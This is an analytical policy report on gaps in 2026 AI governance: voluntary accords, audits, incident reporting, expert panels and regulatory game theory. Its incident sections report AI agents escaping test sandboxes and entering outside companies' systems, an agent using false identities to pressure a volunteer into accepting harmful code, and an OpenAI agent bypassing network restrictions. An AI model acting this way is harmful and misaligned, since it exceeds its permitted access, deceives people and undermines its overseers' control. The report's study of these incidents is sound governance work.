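METR corrected a miscount, exposed the gap between a private estimate and a public statement, and produced a number that Anthropic, in White's letter, broadly accepts. No scorecard could have done this. METR could because Anthropic agreed to the work and accepted its subjects and terms. METR had no power to order the company to slow down or correct a report, and it couldn't examine a developer that refused to let it in.

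### The White House accord

Large American developers have now promised outside checks as a group. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". CCTV News' *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) lists four layers of control for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

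- internal controls and monitoring, including measures to stop models from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team that keeps those controls working and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company corrects what the others find

Companies also promise to watch for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to draft common standards. The accord therefore covers the biological test, but the company still decides how to run it.

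The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties, and no Chinese or European developer signed it. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic presents its new arrangement with METR alongside the accord, but METR had started work seven weeks before the signing, so that audit can't be credited to the accord.

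Auditors also need specific claims to check and an agreed way to check them. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verification. Companies rarely make precise, standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to pass them in training. Accountants can check a company's books against rules known across their profession. Without such rules, six auditors working under the accord could apply six different standards and approve all six companies.

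Payment may also compromise testers' independence. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay their outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. The accord's promise of independence will be more credible if companies publish the terms of their agreements with testers, as METR did.

### Promises that changed

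Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the new policy, it would consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

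The institute's reviewers were scathing about Anthropic's retreat. One wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and others saw an incentive for a race to the bottom, since each company may relax its rules when its rivals do. Although Anthropic is probably right that one company's pause would achieve little if several rivals were close behind, competition was already well known when it made the promise, and a commitment that lapses under competitive pressure is least useful when that pressure is greatest. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a joint pause by many companies in several countries, but none had said what should trigger it or who would judge. A company can't close this coordination gap by improving its own policy.

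OpenAI has since moved in the other direction. In November 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which introduced "safety cases", written arguments with evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This change answers the Future of Life Institute's July recommendation that OpenAI assess internal use before it became widespread. OpenAI also says it can stop the output of a model's job within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

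OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This counts against critics who say that a developer will never stop on its own, but it is a modest precedent because the pause came after something had gone wrong, lasted eleven days, and ended when the company decided to end it.

### From promises to law

Voluntary commitments fill part of the gap for now. Anthropic opened its research data to METR though no law required it to, and without developers' own policies there would be far less testing for biological risks in countries such as Kenya that require none. This protection lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and it is weakest at developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek, which had published no safety framework when the institute graded them.

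Commitments can also hide a gap by giving a government a reason not to legislate. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. Anyone who knows only that the accord provides for independent auditors could easily assume that somebody has the power to act on the auditors' findings. By contrast, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the safety index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

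There is better evidence that promises can lead to law. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, other developers followed, and California's SB 53 then required large developers to have such frameworks. Law also influences promises, since the Future of Life Institute observed companies publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. But SB 53 lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, so a company that deletes a promise no longer has to keep it. Anthropic changed its pause commitment after the law took effect.

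The accord's outside audits would be a natural next step for legislators, who would have to add a common standard, a right of access and an authority that can read material the public can't. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in early December and proposed legislation that included a speed limit on AI that improves itself. An authority would need to measure that speed to enforce the limit. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration from published data range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the company declined to show Parliament the evidence that might narrow the range.

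## Incidents as tests of the rules

After an AI system causes harm, outsiders can check how the rules worked in practice. They can ask whom the system harmed, whom the company had to tell, who could investigate, what remedy followed and how long each step took. A missing step, or one that comes too late to help, points to a gap. One case can show that a gap matters, but not how common the harm is.

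Two recent cases went wrong at different steps. Governments knew almost immediately that the chatbot Grok was producing sexual images of real people, but none of them could stop it everywhere. In the second case, AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The affected organisations had not noticed, and one developer took about three months to find out what its models had done.

### Grok's sexualised images

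In December 2025, users discovered that Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI offers on X, would undress real people in photographs they uploaded. Some of the victims were children. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) cites an estimate of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. At that rate, Grok would have made about 2.4 million images in 15 days, a common deadline for reporting an AI incident.

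Regulators didn't need a report in this case, because the images were circulating publicly. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how regulators responded.

| Place | Response |
|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Banned Grok |
| United Kingdom | The media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation |
| France | Authorities widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices |
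| India | The government demanded compliance reports |
| Brazil | The chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the sexualised content or face legal action |
| European Union | The Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok |
| California | The attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |

Most of these authorities used existing laws, so "ungoverned" is too strong a word. Their main problem was limited territorial reach. According to Just Security, xAI responded by blocking sexualised deepfakes in the places where they are illegal. This block depends on the user's location, so a woman in London gets little protection if a user in a country without such a law can still upload her photograph and post the result online.

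Remedies in the UK and EU were slow. Ofcom opened its investigation in January 2026 and can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it was still issuing updates on the Grok investigation. The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the images first appeared. Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, but their bans also cut off every lawful use of Grok.

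None of this compensates the people in the pictures, since a fine from Ofcom would go to the state. X said, in a statement quoted by Indonesia Tribune, that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. That puts the blame on users, who may be anonymous and live abroad. A victim who sued xAI instead would have to find a court with jurisdiction over the company and persuade it that the maker of the tool was responsible.

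### AI models that entered real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had entered the systems of three other organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

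| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place |
| 23 July | Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs and stopped its cyber tests |
| 24 July | It had identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations |
| 30 July | It published its account |
| 9 September | It disclosed a fourth incident |

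Anthropic acted quickly once it knew about the intrusions, but the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected them. They depended entirely on Anthropic to look for the intrusions and disclose them. In the most serious case, the model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's search was also unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's automated review missed the fourth incident, and that the company later extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more.

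Other developers had similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported one at Meta, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google's model had entered three companies' systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident during a cybersecurity exercise, which it ran 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. AISI counted nineteen such actions, seventeen by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code, which the volunteer refused to do. The activity began on 25 July. AISI detected it on 28 July, shut the tests down within about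 an hour, and found no resulting harm. Because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, the ten runs don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

### Who had to be told, and who could investigate

Anthropic's account mentions telling the affected organisations, Irregular and the operators of a software registry, but it doesn't mention telling a regulator. California's law probably didn't require a report, because nobody died or was injured, and the only trigger that doesn't require harm applies when a model deceives its own developer. In the EU, the duty to report would depend on whether the theft of credentials and data amounted to serious harm to property or broke a law that protects fundamental rights. It was also unclear whether the AI Act covers an escape from a test.

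Older laws might have applied. If the database contained personal data covered by EU law, its owner had to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach. Those 72 hours could not start until Anthropic contacted the owner. The same problem affects any reporting duty that starts when a company learns of an incident, since a developer that doesn't monitor its tests has nothing to report. AISI concedes that it found its incident through general security monitoring, because it had not built anything to monitor the test as it ran.

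METR, the non-profit that audited the pace of Anthropic's research, also agreed to investigate the company's incidents. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts and employees, and allowed the employees to share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. AISI first investigated its own incident, and also planned an outside review by METR. These terms are generous, but METR's access still depends on contracts, whereas French authorities could enter X's offices without the company's consent.

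It is also unclear who would have to pay for any damage. Hacking laws generally require intent, and Anthropic's staff don't seem to have intended a real intrusion. An affected organisation could sue for negligence, but it would have to show that Anthropic, Irregular or both had been careless. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a way to find faults without assigning blame and doesn't settle who is legally liable. The EU's revised product liability rules came too late for these cases, and a model under test may not count as a product on the market. If the harmful code in AISI's test had been accepted and caused damage, the victims might have had claims against a British government body, an American developer, or both.

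### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The wider pause seems to have begun several days after the first run stopped, since *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents on federal websites. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital) dates the restart to 1 October, eleven days after the first run stopped.

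OpenAI made the decision itself. It also set the conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further, and it decided when it had met them. No authority seems to have had a clear power to demand the pause:

- **The US federal government** has only a voluntary review of new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The export controls it used against Anthropic in June restrict who can receive a technology. Stopping a company from training a model on its own computers in the United States would be a different matter.
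- **California** can require reports and seek penalties under SB 53, but the law contains no procedure for halting a training run.
- **The European Commission** can order corrections to models on the EU market. This model was still in training, and whether the AI Act covers a developer's internal work is in dispute.

A court might have granted an injunction to someone facing a specific injury, but that person would first have had to know about the incident. There was also little political support for a compulsory pause. Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

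OpenAI itself argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, that structured safety documentation should be required before a frontier training run of this type continues. It also promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Having stopped voluntarily makes OpenAI more credible on this, although it would also benefit if its rivals had to stop.

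### Reporting duties in the EU and California

The EU and California both require some companies to report incidents. The definitions and deadlines in the table come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), and the last two rows come from Gomez and colleagues.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises catastrophic risk |
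| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Near misses | No general duty | Only the deception trigger |
| Small related incidents added together | No | No |

The EU deadlines in the table are for high-risk systems, and the main rules for those systems don't apply yet. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a deadline in days.

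Gomez and colleagues found that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. If a thief copies the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Similarly, a developer may see in its logs that a model has helped someone with a dangerous pathogen, but it can't see what that person does next, so people may already be ill by the time there is harm to report. Gomez and colleagues propose requiring an immediate report whenever a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, weights are stolen or a developer loses control of a model, even if no one has been harmed.

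A near miss is an event that almost caused harm, such as when the volunteer in AISI's test refused the harmful code. AISI published that event voluntarily, and a company that kept quiet about the same event would probably have broken neither law. Requiring reports of near misses would let regulators learn from failures before they hurt anyone. Sidhu and colleagues note the objection that this would burden companies and the officials who would have to read the reports. Limiting the duty to near misses that could have caused very serious harm would remove much of that burden.

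Small related incidents are harder to handle. Gomez and colleagues designed an eight-step procedure for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and tried it on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for an alert, and three needed no response. The Grok case qualified for escalation only because they assessed all the images together. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, and escalation on severity requires a 4.

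The Grok result is less clear-cut than it looks. Gomez and colleagues report that the case never scored above 3 in any category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, because these don't capture distress or loss of dignity well. They must therefore have used their own judgement to reach a 4. Other assessors might have decided differently, which they acknowledge as a general limitation of their method.

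A legal duty to report incidents is also only part of a working system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether countries have an official reporting channel and a duty to use it, whether reporting covers near misses, and whether institutions share what they learn. It also looks for published records of how officials handled specific incidents since 2024. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether companies report incidents or whether anyone acts on the reports.

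### The OECD's common reporting framework

If every country asks for different information, officials can't easily compare incidents or notice that two reports describe the same fault. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, meant as a benchmark for all countries and sectors. The criteria cover how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, whether several systems were interacting, and whom the incident affected. They also cover whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people had misused the system or relied on it too much.

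Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's framework with the European Commission's draft template for incident reports. The Commission first asks for the product's database number, serial number and software version, along with a brief account of what went wrong, and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. This suits a regulator that needs to find a faulty product quickly, while the OECD's approach is better for spotting patterns across many incidents. A country could use both by asking for a short report first and a fuller one later.

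The OECD's framework is voluntary, and a shared form doesn't determine which incidents companies must report or who receives the reports. Even if California and the EU had both adopted it, Anthropic's break-ins would probably still have gone unreported in California. The framework also uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, so it would need a separate category to collect near misses consistently.

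### A cross-border AI emergency

If a Californian developer discovered that its model was disrupting hospitals in Germany, Kenya and Japan, it might have to report this to California and to the EU's AI Office. But California's SB 53 doesn't require state officials to warn Kenya or Japan, and no general agreement on AI specifies which government would lead the response. Police could use the 24-hour network set up under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, but only for law enforcement and only if their countries have joined the treaty.

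Just Security proposes two arrangements that could be ready within months. The first would require national safety institutes, including China's, to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. The second is a set of notification agreements that would oblige each government to respond as far as its own law allows, with a minimum response that every signatory could manage.

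These arrangements would have helped more with the break-ins than with Grok. An institute that learned of the Hugging Face incident early could have told its counterparts to search their own tests. In the Grok case, governments already had the information. A country whose law allowed the images could have met a minimum duty to respond without stopping the images. To close that gap, governments would have to agree on which images are illegal, and the notification agreements are designed to avoid that question.

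Condon reports that in September President Trump and China's President Xi, whose countries build most frontier models, agreed to share information on AI dangers. Schwab and colleagues summarise a less hopeful argument from the think tank Chatham House, which thinks that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

### Why incident counts are not a rate of harm

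The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. This 55 percent rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI became that much more harmful.

The first difficulty is that the number of recorded incidents depends on media coverage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that incident databases contain only what somebody has made public or submitted voluntarily, and that much of it comes from news articles. If more journalists cover AI, the databases will record more incidents even if nothing else changes. The AI Incident Database also encourages people to submit reports with a leaderboard. Some harms never reach the news, and Anthropic's break-ins in April could not have appeared in any database until the company found them in July.

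Incident counts also depend heavily on definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD runs a separate monitor based on news reports. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses the monitor's data to show a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. If these are annual figures, the OECD's monitor found about 34 times as many incidents in 2024 as the AI Incident Database did.

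Even with an agreed definition, someone has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats deciding what counts as an incident as the foundation of an editor's work. The database has a single entry for Grok's images, although there may have been millions. An editor could count AISI's exercise as one incident, ten runs or nineteen actions, and AISI says the nineteen actions belong to a few connected behaviours.

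Finally, people use AI far more than they did. Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of use, such as the number of conversations or decisions in which something could have gone wrong. If use had doubled between 2024 and 2025 while incidents rose by 55 percent, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22 percent (1.55 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78). If use had grown by only a quarter, the rate would have risen by 24 percent. The databases don't record use, so they can't show whether the rate rose or fell.

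Developers have much better data. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. They also cite an Anthropic study that found a severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Neither figure establishes that the chatbot caused harm, and the two companies measured different things. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on common categories, monitoring them continuously and requiring reports of abnormal rises, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. Until then, each developer chooses what to measure and what level counts as normal.

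## What expert panels, consultations and opinion surveys add

Incidents and company data show how particular systems behaved. For a wider view, governments ask scientists to review the research, invite organisations to submit their priorities, or look at opinion polls. These sources provide different kinds of evidence, though campaigners often cite them together as support for regulation. For the biological-weapons test, a scientific panel can judge whether AI makes such weapons easier to build and how good the tests are. A consultation can show whether health ministries want a testing rule more than they want staff who could run the test. A poll can show whether voters would support the rule. Checking whether a country already has such a rule still requires reading its law.

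### What the UN panel found

The widest expert review comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. In its preliminary report, published in July, the panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and companies' own commitments. It calls these instruments fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level, and finds that they rarely include measures of their real-world effect. Some measure only inputs, so a company might count the staff it has trained in biosecurity without checking whether its model gives dangerous help less often.

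The panel also says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about how effective these instruments are. Researchers mostly don't know whether the rules work, which is weaker than finding that they fail. The panel plans a separate brief on the question, and its first full report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The figure of 40 calls for some caution. The panel says it drew up its own inventory, but for the number it cites a database of risk-reduction measures from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also produced one of the coded inventories of AI law. Companies carry out many such measures internally, so the database could make governance look more concentrated in companies than it is.

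The panel's most useful finding for deciding who could close a gap is its conclusion that most countries, including many advanced economies, can't assess frontier models. The summary gives no number, and the support elsewhere in the report is indirect. One source is a 2024 journal article about the shortage of technical staff in rich countries' governments, published when the first safety institutes were only months old. Another is a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, which measures participation, not the ability to test models. The conclusion is still plausible, because the panel also notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If it is right, Kenya could adopt the EU's testing duty but would have nobody able to check the results.

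The panel adds that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not just the model. Early tests of the model are still useful, but a model that can't design a pathogen by itself may do better once a customer connects it to laboratory software. A law that requires only the early test would leave this risk untested.

### The International AI Safety Report

The UN panel's findings resemble those of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which covers only general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report, published in February, found that a few regimes were beginning to make risk management practices legal requirements.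 It also found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations, and that misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download, was especially hard to prevent and trace.

The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already written in a November 2025 update that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and had called the remaining gaps "significant" (Bengio, 2025). The UN panel reached much the same conclusion eight months later, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Bengio also co-chairs that panel and its section on governance cites the safety report for the claim that instruments are fragmented and insufficient. The safety report is slightly more encouraging about the law, perhaps because it deals with the kind of AI on which the EU and California have legislated.

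### How the panel reached agreement

The UN panel worked fast. It first met in March, then held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, she explains that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". The report's disclaimer makes the weaker claim that there is a broad consensus and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell which findings divided the members, or what the panel dropped to reach agreement.

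Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object to this smoothing because the panel's job is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They add that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues say the missing disclosures are not evidence of capture. They are not opposed to the idea of a panel, since Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

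Bengio defended the design at the launch, arguing that scientists should establish the facts and governments should decide what they want. He thought that if the panel recommended policies, its work would become political and the evidence would suffer. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, thinks the panel benefits from its freedom from governments because it can choose its own methods and report every year, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

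These arguments address the worry about government influence better than the worry about company influence. Outsiders can't check a promise of independence without knowing who pays the panel's members, and other international scientific bodies already collect declarations of this kind from their members. Still, industry influence is unlikely to explain the panel's findings on governance, because the panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel's closeness to the UN is more relevant to those findings. The panel describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and a UN office with its own policy mandate coordinates the panel's secretariat.

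Tucker and colleagues also think the panel dwells on the inadequacy of largely untested frameworks when it could have built on laws already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules. The dates only partly support this criticism, because the panel published its report a month before the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models and could not have known how well enforcement would work.

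### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to write good rules, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The UN panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", citing the International AI Safety Report.

The case for acting early is strongest where the harm is irreversible. Conclusive proof that a model can help terrorists start a pandemic might come only after they have started one. Research is also slow. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, and the models keep improving in the meantime. UN News (2026) quotes Secretary-General Guterres telling governments "do not wait". Even in the Grok case, where everybody could see the harm, the EU's ban took about a year.

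But an early rule may target the wrong risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them later. Bengio himself said that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in two years, and that some researchers expect progress to level off, although he saw no evidence of this happening. Tucker and colleagues fear that talk of inadequate governance will push states into reckless interventions. Their example is the American export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026. Officials imposed it and then reversed it 18 days later at their own discretion, without a statutory procedure.

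How much evidence a government needs for a rule depends on what the rule would do. The panel lists biological misuse among its evidence gaps because studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy dangerous organisms, but scientists poorly understand the extent of the risk. The existing evidence is enough to justify requiring developers of frontier models to run the biological test, because the results would supply some of the missing evidence and a legislature could repeal the requirement if the danger proved small. It is a weaker basis for writing a permanent pass mark into law or banning a whole class of models. Even a testing requirement can go wrong if the prescribed test soon becomes too easy, so a date for reviewing the method would help.

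### What 1,500 submissions asked for

Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The governments' choice fits the panel's finding about expertise, since a ministry is well placed to know whether it lacks the skills to test a model. It may also reflect self-interest, because capacity-building often brings money and training from abroad.

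The result doesn't show that governments care little about safety. The OECD (2026) submission shows that respondents could choose up to four of seven themes, so a government could choose both. ITU's announcement ranks the themes without giving percentages, so the two may have been almost level.

The design of the list probably helped safety. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was at the top and was broad enough to attract both a biosecurity researcher and a trade union worried about hiring software. Ethical concerns were split among separate entries for human rights, for accountability and human oversight, and for social and ethical implications. The ranking might have been different if ethics had had one entry and safety three.

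The respondents also selected themselves. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the most. This gave a hearing to people often overlooked in AI policy, but the submissions aren't a representative sample of those regions. Organisations that see no use in UN talks had little reason to write. ITU describes participants' wish for the process to continue as an area of consensus, based on more than 500 submissions, roughly a third of the total.

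Some submissions also repeat expert findings. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report on the growing evidence of harm to support its choice of safety. The submission is good evidence of what the Forum wants, but it adds no new evidence of harm.

### Surveys of experts and the public

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide whom to ask. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what those companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit them, among other measures. This gives the biological test a benchmark with support beyond EU law.

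The survey is less useful for ranking priorities, because the experts on average agreed with all 50 statements. Respondents could agree with every statement, but a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The researchers also chose the experts, and some of the 41 who didn't reply may have thought the exercise misguided. Agreement that companies should do something also doesn't show that a law would make them do it, and Romanosky and colleagues considered the effect of such laws uncertain.

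The public is mostly worried about AI, at least in the United States. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73 percent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That question names a frightening outcome and the figure combines two levels of concern, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. The overall negative view doesn't depend on the wording, however. Our World in Data compared five American surveys in November and found more people negative than positive about AI in every one.

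In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and less nervous about it than people in Europe and North America. Some of this difference may come from the samples, because Ipsos's international surveys are mostly online and, in poorer countries, tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than average.

Nervousness is also a poor guide to where rules are missing. Europeans are among the more nervous, yet the EU has more binding law on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues studied. People may worry because there is no law, because they doubt that the law is enforced, or because they have never heard of it. The questions about speed, survival and excitement can't separate these reasons, since none of them tests what respondents know about the law. If a German and a Kenyan both tell a pollster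 that developers should have to check their models for biological risks, the poll records the same answer, although that duty has applied in Germany since August 2025 and doesn't exist in Kenya.

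## What states can close alone or in small groups

A country that adopts a strict AI rule has to fund a regulator and may lose investment to other countries. If the rule makes a widely used model safer, people in other countries benefit too, although their governments have paid nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to act, even when all of them want the rule.

In an example with two states, a strict rule costs the state that adopts it 3 units, in money or lost business. The rule prevents 4 units of harm that would have fallen equally on both states, so each avoids 2 units. The table compares each state's result with what it would be if neither had the rule.

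| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | A +1, B +1 | A −1, B +2 |
| **State A is lax** | A +2, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If states A and B are both strict, they remove 8 units of harm, so each gains 4 and gives up 3. If only A is strict, each gains 2, but only A gives up 3. A therefore does better by staying lax whatever B does (it nets 2 instead of 1 if B is strict, and 0 instead of −1 if B is lax), and the same is true of B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which they end up with no rule, although both would be better off if both were strict.

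A small alliance may still face this problem. If ten states share the harm equally and *k* of them adopt the rule, each member's net gain is 4*k*/10 − 3. Each member would lose 0.2 in an alliance of seven and gain 0.2 in an alliance of eight, but the two states outside the alliance of eight would gain 3.2 each.

The dilemma disappears when the harm stays in one country. If hiring software mistreats only applicants in A, A gives up 3 units by regulating it and gets all 4 units of the benefit, so it has no reason to wait for B. This may help explain why governments have legislated more about uses of AI than about the dangerous abilities of models, though they also had older laws on discrimination and fraud to build on.

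The numbers are invented, and governments have no established figure for how much harm a biological-weapons test of AI models prevents. A government that thinks the test prevents almost no harm will refuse the rule even if every other state offers to adopt it at the same time.

### The Brussels effect

Now suppose A's market is too valuable for a developer to leave, and it is cheaper for the developer to sell one version of its model everywhere than to maintain two. A's rule then protects people in both states and removes 8 units of harm. A's share is 4 and its cost is still 3, so it now gains 1 by acting alone, while B gains 4 without passing a law.

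*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* credits the theory of the "Brussels effect" to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who wanted to explain why businesses so often comply with EU requirements. Researchers call the effect de facto when companies change their products worldwide, and de jure when other legislatures copy the law.

Switzerland seems to be in B's position. An expert who reviewed Schwab and colleagues' results for the country said it lacks rules on general-purpose AI because it relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act.

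A can gain even if only part of the rule's effect reaches B. If a share *p* of the effect reaches B, A's result is (4 + 4*p*)/2 − 3, or 2*p* − 1, so A gains only if *p* is more than half. The dispute over AI is essentially about how large that share is.

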